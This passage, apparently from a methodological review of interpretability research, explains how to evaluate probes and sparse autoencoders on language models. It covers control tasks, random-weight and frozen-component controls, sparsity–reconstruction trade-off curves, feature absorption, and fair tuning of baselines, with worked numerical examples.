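With a probe, the danger is that it learns the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word, using activations from ELMo, a language model of the time. For their control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same everywhere, so that "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to memorise the tags word by word. They defined

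Selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden-layer probe is the most accurate of the three, but it can memorise almost any tagging, so its extra 0.1 points are weak evidence about ELMo. The control also changed a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because probes can identify the word more easily from that layer.

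The random labels have to follow a rule that a probe could learn. If every occurrence of a word had its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on new text, and every probe would look selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review that presents control tasks as a standard method, refers only to random labels for inputs.

Critics accepted the need for a control but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control gives each word a single tag, although a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. It argues that this makes the task unlike real language and ideal for a probe that only memorises. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels given the activations, and reports that this removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

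In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that gets its answers by prompting the language model scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations hold no information about the control task's random tags. That assumption is doubtful because each tag depends only on the word, and activations usually reveal which word they belong to. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers.

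A better control copies the particular shortcut that a reader should worry about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, to show how well a probe can exploit position alone. The other shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link to individual activations. All 50 probes at the paper's main layers beat the shuffled control. On average they led by 0.284 in AUROC when the model was Llama 3.1 8B, and by 0.263 when it was Qwen 2.5 7B. (AUROC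 is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

### SAEs on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, brought the random-weights control to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also published the weights from before training, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with these versions:

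- The model before any training.
- The trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings kept. (Embeddings are the vectors that represent each token at the input.)
- A noise control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector for every token, so that even the same word never looks the same twice.

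They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on each version and had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 latents per SAE. Their main score was "fuzzing", in which a judge model reads the description and a passage with some tokens marked, then predicts whether the latent is active on those tokens. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

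A random network can produce describable latents because it still turns each token into its own recognisable pattern. One latent from the untrained model was active on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaching, medical simulators and running shoes. This latent is easy to describe, but it reflects the spelling of a word and nothing the model learned.

To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens:

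H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token i. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has 2 bits. In the random versions, entropy was low, and latents with higher entropy had worse descriptions. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, and some latents were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. The trained models had more abstract latents, but this difference was not visible in the average interpretability score.

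The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Its later title is a narrower claim about the metrics, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

Karvonen and colleagues then ran SAEBench on a similar pair. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B before and after training. They report significantly higher scores for the trained model on most metrics, except TPP. The lead was clear on sparse probing and SCR but slight on automated interpretability. On the metrics that use labelled concepts, the untrained model's SAEs did about as well as the raw residual stream values, or worse. On automated interpretability, both sets of SAEs did much better than the raw values.

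The two studies mostly measured different things. A latent for "trainers" is easy to describe, so it does well on automated interpretability, but it does little to help detect a profession or the sentiment of a review. On the one score both studies used, Karvonen and colleagues also found only a small gap between trained and random models. They suggest that part of the remaining difference comes from their judge, which picks out whole passages instead of checking marked tokens. This can't explain much, because Heap and colleagues also tried passage-level scoring, including on Pythia-1B, and again found similar results for both kinds of model.

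Of the SAEBench results, sparse probing is the most informative, given how badly SCR and TPP did in Chanin's audit. Even on the sparse probing tasks, an ordinary probe on the untrained model's residual stream reached 84% accuracy, compared with 94% for the trained model. The words in a text reveal a lot about its topic, and a random network preserves much of that information. So 84%, which is well above chance, is a fair baseline for judging what the model learned on these tasks. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that they designed their metrics to compare SAEs on the same model, and that TPP is misleading across models because the untrained model's probes start from a much lower accuracy.

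### SAEs with frozen random parts

Random weights test whether a score depends on the model's training, but not whether it depends on the SAE's. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, released in February 2026, tests that on real activations, using three restricted SAEs:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions that the latents write are random and never change. The encoder trains as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder trains as usual.
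- **Frozen encoder.** The directions that decide when each latent is active are random and never change. The activation threshold and the decoder still train.

The experiments covered layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, at L0 values of 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320. Each SAE had 32 latents for each entry in the activation (73,728 in total for Gemma) and was trained on 500 million tokens. The main comparisons used BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

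According to the paper's abstract, the controls match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The causal editing score comes from the RAVEL benchmark and averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. For example, an edit might be meant to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak.

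No single control produced all three headline numbers. The table gives the results for the setting they come from, BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretability | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | no average given | 0.692 | 0.554 |
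| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The interpretability and editing figures come from the soft-frozen decoder (the abstract has 0.87 where the main text has 0.88), and the sparse probing figure comes from the frozen decoder. The strictly frozen versions do much worse on reconstruction and editing.

Comparisons with controls also depend on where each scale starts. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it would change none of the intended facts and preserve all the others. The frozen decoder's gain over that baseline is only about a quarter of the trained SAE's (0.054 against 0.220). At layer 19, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the controls scored between 0.491 and 0.509. These scores are all close to the baseline, so their similarity is little evidence about what an SAE needs to learn.

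Guessing scores 0.50 in sparse probing, and the frozen decoder achieves 87% of the trained SAE's gain over guessing. But Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 at the same layer by probing the raw entries of the residual stream, and the share falls to about 59% if gains are measured from that score. The frozen encoder, with 73,728 random latents, did no better than the 2,304 raw entries. This raises a doubt about the paper's explanation that some latents in such a large dictionary will match a concept by chance.

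The paper also tested whether the trained SAEs' leads were larger than chance would explain, with three seeds for each comparison. Across both architectures and all three sites, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Training therefore usually helps, but often by less than the trained SAE's score alone suggests. The other 19 comparisons on the last two metrics don't show that the trained SAE and its control perform equally well, because three seeds can easily miss a real difference.

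### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The closest matches on interpretability and editing depend on the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters whether this control has really been kept from learning. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. If r is the random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it, the latent can end up at

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

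Training can adjust u freely, so a latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given feature would have a similarity of only about 0.1.

The paper argues that a soft-frozen SAE can't represent real features, because the chance that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That is the chance that some latent can point exactly at the feature. A much looser match, with a similarity of 0.6, may be enough to change the model's output about Paris.

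Tighter limits support the same reading. When decoder directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to their random starting directions, the causal editing score was still 0.681. When the directions started from the same kind of random values but couldn't move, the score fell to 0.562. Allowing that small movement raised the score more than all further loosening of the limit, so a little learning in an SAE's decoder has a large effect. These results don't show that editing works without learned directions.

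The paper justifies 0.8 by noting that the decoder directions of ordinary SAEs change little early in training. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to where they began. The paper takes this as a sign that SAEs can reconstruct well without discovering new directions. It also means that the soft-frozen SAE is closer to a mildly restricted version of the real method than to a random control.

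Both decoder controls are also limited because sparse probing and automated interpretability do not use the decoder, as Chanin's shuffling test showed, and the encoder in these controls trains freely. Their scores show that latents can respond to recognisable concepts even when their decoder directions are mostly random. The frozen encoder is a better control for testing whether a latent's response needs to be learned, and it did clearly worse on interpretability.

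### Using the controls

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends four steps for anyone who presents standard metrics as evidence that a new SAE has learned meaningful features:

1. Train all three controls with the same data and settings as the new SAE. Draw the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the covariance of real activations, and the other two controls' directions uniformly.
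2. Score the new SAE and the controls on every metric used to support the claim.
3. Use several seeds where possible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately, without turning them into a single pass or fail.

These controls take a moderate amount of compute, about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor per SAE in these experiments. They also need checking, because beating a control that failed to train is not evidence that a method works. On Llama, the JumpReLU frozen decoder built as step 1 recommends had evidently failed to train, since its explained variance was 0.000 and its sparse-probing accuracy was exactly 0.500.

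A paper that compares two SAEs should build the controls for both. Suppose a new architecture scores 0.74 on sparse probing and an old one scores 0.72, while their frozen-decoder versions score 0.71 and 0.69. The new architecture still leads by 0.02 when neither SAE can learn its directions, so its lead probably doesn't come from learning better ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes its results as a contribution to evaluation standards and "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". Its conclusions became more cautious over time. The February abstract concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's mechanisms. The abstract in the programme of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, concludes that current metrics are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The experiments support the second conclusion much better than the first.

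## Comparing whole trade-off curves instead of single scores

An SAE that uses more latents per token usually reconstructs activations better. If a new SAE has higher explained variance and a higher L0 than an old one, the better reconstruction may come entirely from the extra latents. Researchers therefore compare SAEs on both measures over a range of sparsity levels.

Result A dominates result B if A is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of results that no other result dominates. For sparsity and reconstruction, A dominates B when

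L0(A) ≤ L0(B) and EV(A) ≥ EV(B)

and at least one of these inequalities is strict. (EV is explained variance.) For example, an SAE with an L0 of 40 and an EV of 0.76 dominates one with an L0 of 50 and an EV of 0.75. If the second SAE had an EV of 0.78, neither would dominate the other, and both would be on the frontier.

A method's curve connects the results of SAEs trained in the same way at different sparsity levels. One method reconstructs better than another over a range of L0 if its curve is higher throughout that range.

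### Matching sparsity

Suppose a paper reports these results:

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 0.74 |
| New method | 80 | 0.80 |
| Baseline | 160 | 0.84 |

Compared with the first row, the new method seems to gain 0.06, but it also uses twice as many latents. None of the three results dominates another. The useful comparison is with the baseline at an L0 of 80, which a reader can estimate by interpolation. A logarithmic scale for L0 makes sense here because each extra latent tends to help less than the one before:

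EV at 80 ≈ 0.74 + (log 80 − log 40)/(log 160 − log 40) × (0.84 − 0.74) = 0.74 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.79

The gain is now 0.01. Equivalently, the baseline would need an L0 of about 92 to reach 0.80, so the new method uses about 13% fewer active latents for the same score.

Interpolating on L0 itself, rather than its logarithm, would give the baseline 0.773 and the new method a gain of 0.027. The choice of scale therefore changes the estimated gain by 0.017, which is more than the 0.01 gain found on the logarithmic scale. Both estimates also assume a straight line between the two baseline results. If the true curve lies above that line on the logarithmic scale, the baseline scores above 0.79 and the gain is smaller than 0.01. The best solution is to train a baseline SAE at an L0 of 80. This is easy for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, because the researcher sets their L0 directly. SAEs with a sparsity penalty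 often miss their target L0, so comparisons that include them usually need some interpolation.

### Missing points and crossing curves

If a paper gives one result for its new method and a curve for the baseline, a reader can interpolate as above. If it gives only one result for each method and neither dominates, a reader can't tell from those results which method reconstructs better at the same L0. A published curve for a similar baseline can still serve as a rough check. In the example, the baseline gains 0.05 each time its L0 doubles, so a rival that leads by 0.06 at twice the L0 would lead by only about 0.01 at equal L0.

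Interpolation also fails when the curves cover separate ranges. SAEBench includes a baseline that uses principal component analysis (PCA), which describes activations along perpendicular axes chosen to capture as much variance as possible. This baseline keeps every axis, so it reconstructs perfectly, but its L0 is about 2,304 on Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs only go up to an L0 of about 1,000, and extending their curves to 2,304 would be guesswork. A fairer comparison could use only the 80 largest PCA values on each token, alongside an SAE with an L0 of 80.

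Curves that cross need a different kind of conclusion. Take two invented methods:

| L0 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EV of method A | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| EV of method B | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

A is better at 40 latents and below, and B is better at 80 and above. A paper should report this and leave the choice to users, who know how many latents they can inspect. Averaging the curves hides this difference and lets an author determine which method wins by choosing the range. On a logarithmic scale, the average height between 20 and 80 is 0.755 for A and 0.735 for B, but between 40 and 160 it is 0.795 for A and 0.813 for B.

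Hypervolume, another common summary, has the same weakness. It measures the area of all the results that a method dominates, up to a reference point that stands for the worst result worth counting. Suppose method P has a single result with an L0 of 40 and an EV of 0.74, and method Q has one with an L0 of 80 and an EV of 0.84. With a reference point at an L0 of 160 and an EV of 0, the hypervolumes are

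P: (160 − 40) × 0.74 = 88.8
Q: (160 − 80) × 0.84 = 67.2

P wins with one reference point, but Q wins when the reference point is at an L0 of 1,000, with a hypervolume of 772.8 against P's 710.4. A paper that reports an area or a hypervolume should print the curves next to it and explain how it chose the limits.

To show how scores change with SAE width, Karvonen and colleagues average all results with an L0 between 40 and 200. They warn readers not to use these averages to compare architectures, because the SAEs of different architectures are spread differently over that range.

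### What SAEBench found

SAEBench compares whole curves for many scores. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven architectures: ReLU, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and P-anneal, which gradually changes its sparsity penalty during training. They used three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and L0 values from about 20 to 1,000, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of Pythia-160M. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

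They scored the SAEs on eight metrics:

| Quality | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing, feature absorption |
| Disentanglement | SCR, TPP, RAVEL, unlearning |

The unlearning test uses latents to remove dangerous biology knowledge from a model and checks whether other knowledge remains. The main results are for SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

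The reconstruction ranking depends on sparsity. Below an L0 of 100, the architectures are clearly separated, from best to worst: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal, ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the first five perform about equally well, and only P-anneal and ReLU do worse. A test of a Gated SAE against a BatchTopK SAE would therefore show a clear win for BatchTopK at an L0 of 40 but nearly a tie at 300.

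The ranking of SAEs also depends on the metric. Gated SAEs beat P-anneal on loss recovered but consistently lose to it on absorption. ReLU SAEs do worst on loss recovered, yet those with an L0 above 200 score best of all when a probe may use only one latent, which a comparison restricted to the usual L0 values would have missed.

Matryoshka SAEs have the largest mismatch between reconstruction and other scores. Bussmann and colleagues report the following at an L0 of 40, again with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B:

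| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Absorption rate (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed to detect a first letter | 1 | 3 |

They expected the small loss in reconstruction because the nested training prevents the SAE from saving latents by breaking up general concepts. At larger L0 values, the loss has little practical effect, since the language model predicts text about equally well from either reconstruction. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) at L0 values between 40 and 200, but often lost this lead above 200.

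### The Matryoshka result without SCR and TPP

Two of those five leads carry little weight now that SCR and TPP have failed Chanin's audit. The other three vary in strength.

The absorption lead is very large, but the test covers only the first letters of words. Chanin left the absorption test out of the audit because it diagnoses one failure and doesn't score overall quality. RAVEL, which tests edits such as moving Paris to Japan, did well in the parts of the audit that could include it. Its main score barely changed when Chanin repeated the evaluation on the same SAE, but fell from 0.70 to 0.29 when the decoder's directions were shuffled. RAVEL therefore measures something about the directions, which sparse probing doesn't measure. However, Chanin couldn't check RAVEL against known features, because it needs a real language model to edit.

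The lead of Matryoshka SAEs is least impressive on sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues found that all the architectures scored within a narrow range, and they describe Matryoshka SAEs as only "near best" in their post about the release.

Synthetic data provide further support that doesn't depend on SCR or TPP. After finding that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied how often features occur, how strongly they correlate and how deep their hierarchies go. Matryoshka SAEs stayed ahead on both recovery and detection, but the old ReLU SAE overtook them in recovery when the strength of each feature varied widely. The test favours Matryoshka SAEs, because about two thirds of the synthetic features belong to hierarchies, which the Matryoshka design is meant to handle. However, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used a different recovery score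 on the same benchmark and ranked Matryoshka last of four.

Among large SAEs on Gemma 2 2B at ordinary sparsity levels, Matryoshka SAEs keep general concepts more intact and allow cleaner edits of facts, but reconstruct activations slightly less accurately. Results on the smaller Pythia model followed a different pattern. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that Matryoshka SAEs disentangle concepts better than every alternative.

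### Sweeping L0 for every metric

Karvonen and colleagues advise anyone with a new SAE method to train several SAEs with L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside baselines trained in the same way. Many of their metrics correlate strongly with sparsity, so a method can appear to improve one of them only because its SAEs have a different L0. A lead across the whole range is also less likely to be noise than a lead at a single L0 value.

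This applies to much more than reconstruction. In Karvonen and colleagues' results, a lower L0 often helps automated interpretability, while a higher L0 improves RAVEL scores and reduces absorption. Sparse probing scores sometimes peak in between. A new SAE at an L0 of 150 should therefore show less absorption than an old one at 40, even if the new design contributes nothing. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise for general use, but found no value that was best for every task.

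### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Even a complete curve can favour the wrong SAE, because both measures on its axes can improve while the latents get worse. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate this with the token "short". Suppose a language model has one direction for "starts with S" and another for "short", and adds both when the token is "short". Take 100 tokens that start with S, five of which are "short".

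A clean SAE has one latent for each direction. The S latent is active on all 100 tokens and the "short" latent on five, for an average of 1.05 active latents per token. In a second SAE, the "short" latent writes both directions, so the S latent can stay off on those five tokens. The S latent is then active on only 95 tokens, which lowers the average to 1.00. Both SAEs reconstruct these directions perfectly.

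| | Clean SAE | Absorbing SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the two directions | perfect | perfect |
| Average active latents | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| S words that the S latent detects | 100% | 95% |

By the definition above, the absorbing SAE dominates the clean one, yet its S latent means "starts with S, except in 'short'". A researcher who studied only this latent might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "short". The same incentive exists whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study a related shortcut, in which one general latent replaces several specific ones, and derive how large the sparsity penalty has to be before this lowers the training loss.

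The Matryoshka design removes part of the incentive. If the S latent belongs to the first group and the "short" latent to a later one, the first group has to reconstruct "short" without the "short" latent, so switching off the S latent would increase the error.

SAEBench measures absorption as follows:

1. Train a logistic-regression probe for each first letter, to get a direction for that letter.
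2. Find the latent that best detects the letter, and add further latents as long as each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. These are the letter's main latents.
3. Take new tokens that the probe classifies correctly, and look for those where the main latents supply less of the letter's direction than the activation contains.
4. On these tokens, measure how much of the direction the other latents supply, and compute

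absorption = others / (others + main)

If the main latents supply 0.2 and other latents supply 0.6, the absorption on that token is 0.75. The final score is the average over all tokens the probe classifies correctly, counting tokens without absorption as zero. SAEBench plots one minus this score, so higher is better.

*A is for Absorption* (2024), which introduced the idea of feature absorption, found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. This is a problem for the usual way of reporting progress, because a wider dictionary and a lower L0 also help an SAE look good on a reconstruction curve.

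A low absorption score can be misleading too. In the first version of SAEBench, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other architectures. Karvonen and colleagues later improved the training of the ReLU SAEs, which then had the most absorption. They think the original result came from a large number of dead latents, which never activate. A dead latent can't absorb anything, so a paper that claims reduced absorption should also report the share of latents that are dead.

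Gao and colleagues imagined the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1. It would dominate every real SAE on the graph, although it would explain nothing about the model.

### When L0 is too low

Comparing SAEs by their trade-off curves assumes that every L0 is a legitimate choice with its own best reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) disputes this, arguing that an SAE can learn the right features only if its L0 is close to the number of features that are really active.

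To illustrate the problem, suppose two perpendicular features, a and b, each have strength 1. They appear together in 60% of inputs, and each appears alone in 20%. The SAE has two latents but may use only one per input.

An SAE with the correct latents, one for a and one for b, perfectly reconstructs either feature when it appears alone. When both are present, it misses one of them, for a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.6. If the first latent instead points halfway between a and b, the SAE perfectly reconstructs both the pair and b alone. It errs only on a alone, where the squared error is 0.5, so the average error is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Training will therefore favor the mixed latent, and ranking SAEs by reconstruction at this L0 will place the SAE with the mixed latent above the one with the correct latents.

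Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect with 50 synthetic features, of which 11 were active on average. They built an SAE by hand with the correct directions and compared it with a trained SAE. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the hand-built one. At an L0 of 11, the trained SAE learned the correct features. They also proved that, in their setting, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low, so training moves away from it. In one test with five features, they started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8 when the true value was 2, and its latents still drifted into mixtures of features.

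Setting L0 too high also mixed features but left many latents correct, whereas setting it too low damaged all of them. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

Since the true L0 of a real model is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions as a diagnostic, which needs no labels. Latents that mix features have some of those features in common, so their directions overlap more. In the synthetic data, this overlap was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best at about the same L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, which by this evidence is too low.

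The evidence from real models is weaker than the synthetic result. On one Gemma layer, the overlap stayed near its minimum over a wide range of L0, so the diagnostic could exclude very low values but couldn't identify the best one. The diagnostic also matched probing performance less well at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others in the same SAE, so there may be no single correct value.

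Their result still means that a lead in reconstruction at an L0 of 20 or 40 is poor evidence of better features, because the lead may come from mixing features more effectively. Comparing two methods at the same L0 may also be unfair to one of them. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the overlap was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs, so a sweep that stops at 200 could miss the best setting for JumpReLU. Extending the sweep to 320 or beyond, as SAEBench did, is a sensible precaution.

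### One score or several

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine SAEBench's eight metrics and several sparsity levels into one score. The metrics differ in scale and noise, and users care about different things, so any set of weights would be arbitrary and could hide important trade-offs.

The Matryoshka figures above show how arbitrary the result can be. Suppose a combined score gives weight w to explained variance and 1 − w to freedom from absorption, which is 0.95 for Matryoshka and 0.51 for BatchTopK. Then

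Matryoshka: 0.70w + 0.95(1 − w)
BatchTopK: 0.72w + 0.51(1 − w)

BatchTopK wins only if w is above about 0.96. A common way to make scales comparable is to rescale each metric so that the worse SAE gets 0 and the better one gets 1. With that rescaling, BatchTopK wins whenever w is above 0.5. Neither version is more correct. The result depends on how much absorption a user would accept in exchange for 0.02 of explained variance, which the benchmark can't measure.

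Counting the bits needed to transmit an SAE's description of the data would be a less arbitrary way to combine sparsity with other criteria. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this method can only compare SAEs that reconstruct the data nearly equally well, so we can't use it to choose the L0 for a given width.

There is still a good case for single scores. Someone choosing one SAE needs a rule that selects one, and a frontier may leave ten candidates. Reporting many metrics also gives authors more chances to find a win. If a new method were as good as the old one and each of eight metrics were an independent coin toss, the new method would win on at least one with probability 1 − (1/2)⁸, or more than 99%. The probability is lower for real metrics because they are correlated. An author can avoid the problem by naming one decisive score before running the experiment.

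A single number works best when a user has one fixed purpose and can set a limit on everything else. SAEBench's unlearning score is an example. Karvonen and colleagues try 16 settings for each SAE and discard any that leave the model with an accuracy of 0.99 or less on unrelated questions it could previously answer. The score is the lowest accuracy on dangerous biology questions among the remaining settings. Because side effects are limited in advance, nobody has to weigh a drop in biology accuracy against a drop in, say, history accuracy. Similarly, someone choosing an SAE for manual inspection could take the one with the best sparse-probing accuracy among those with an L0 of at most 100. Researchers who recommend a method for general use can't assume one purpose, so they should publish the curves to let each user compute their own number.

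## Choosing baselines and tuning them as hard as the new method

A trade-off curve compares a new SAE with a baseline that the same researchers trained, perhaps badly. Before believing that the new SAE is better, a reviewer should check which methods the paper compares it against and how much work went into each.

### Which baselines to expect

The obvious baseline is the strongest current method of the same kind. For a new SAE, the ReLU SAE is rarely the strongest, since nearly every later design reconstructs activations better. The right baseline also depends on the paper's claim. Based on SAEBench's results, a paper about reconstruction at an L0 of 40 should include a BatchTopK SAE, and a paper about feature absorption should include a Matryoshka SAE.

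A paper should also compare its method with the simplest one that does the same job. For detecting a known concept, that means logistic regression on the activations, and perhaps a single raw neuron. For steering, it means a difference-in-means vector or a plain request in the prompt. These methods take little compute and can be hard to beat. When Bhalla and colleagues steered four models towards ten topics, such as coffee and chess, changing the models' internal features often made the text less coherent and worked less well than a prompt. AxBench gave similar results for steering, and SAE probes have also had trouble beating logistic regression.

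Finally, researchers should test the new method with its new part removed. Suppose an old SAE has an explained variance of 0.75, a new one has 0.80, and the new one without its new activation function has 0.79. The activation function then accounts for only 0.01 of the gain. The other 0.04 may come from something the old design could also use, such as a different initialization. Karvonen and colleagues found that initializing the decoder as the transpose of the encoder was important for avoiding dead latents. If only the new SAE is initialized this way, the resulting benefit will look like a benefit of its architecture, even though any SAE could have it. The reduced version also needs its own tuning, because it may work best with different settings.

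### How much extra trials are worth

*Use Proper Baselines!* (Reiter, 2018) describes a PhD student whose algorithm did slightly better than a published baseline but far better than baselines he had implemented himself. He had carefully tuned his algorithm but not those baselines.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each trial's score is a random draw from the same normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of n trials is

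μ + cₙσ

where cₙ depends only on n:

| Trials (n) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cₙ | 0 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 |
| Expected gain if σ = 0.01 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.022 |

Reporting the best of 20 trials for the new method but a single trial for the baseline gives the new method an average lead of about 0.019 even when the two are equally good. Reporting the best of five trials for the baseline would cut this lead to 0.007. The first few trials matter most, so even a small search for the baseline removes much of the bias.

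How to interpret the gain depends on why the trials differed. If all 20 trials have the same settings, they differ only by chance, for example in which passages the judge model was given. The winner is then no better than the others, and its lead will disappear when someone scores it again. If the trials differ in something that matters, such as the learning rate, the winner really is better, and anyone who uses its settings will benefit. But the baseline might have improved just as much with the same search, so the lead doesn't show which method is better.

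Most searches mix the two. If differences between settings have a standard deviation of σₛ and evaluation noise has one of σₑ, and both are normal and independent, then

real share of the gain = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₑ²)

With σₛ = 0.006 and σₑ = 0.008, the total standard deviation is again 0.01, so the best of 20 trials still looks 0.019 better than an average one. Only 36% of this, about 0.007, is real. To remove the other 0.012, researchers can choose the settings on validation data and then score the winner on new data. The 0.007 will remain, and only tuning the baseline equally can show whether it comes from the method or from the tuning.

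### Drawing the expected best score

Instead of one best score per method, authors can show how the best score grows with the number of trials. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, introduced a way to do this that needs no experiments beyond the search itself. It works as follows:

1. Choose a range for each setting, and draw N combinations at random.
2. Train the method with each combination and score it on validation data.
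3. For every n from 1 to N, compute the expected best score of n trials.
4. Plot this against n, or against n times the average cost of a trial if the methods differ in cost.

The formula for step 3 is

E(n) = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the distinct scores v that occurred. P(V ≤ v) is the share of the N trials that scored v or less, and P(V < v) is the share that scored less than v. The bracket is the probability that v is the highest of n scores drawn at random from those trials. The calculation assumes random search, so it doesn't apply if researchers adjusted settings by hand after seeing each result.

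For example, take five trials each for two invented methods. Method A scored 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74. Method B scored 0.56, 0.64, 0.68, 0.74 and 0.78. With n = 2, the brackets are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so for B

E(2) = (1 × 0.56 + 3 × 0.64 + 5 × 0.68 + 7 × 0.74 + 9 × 0.78) / 25 = 0.723

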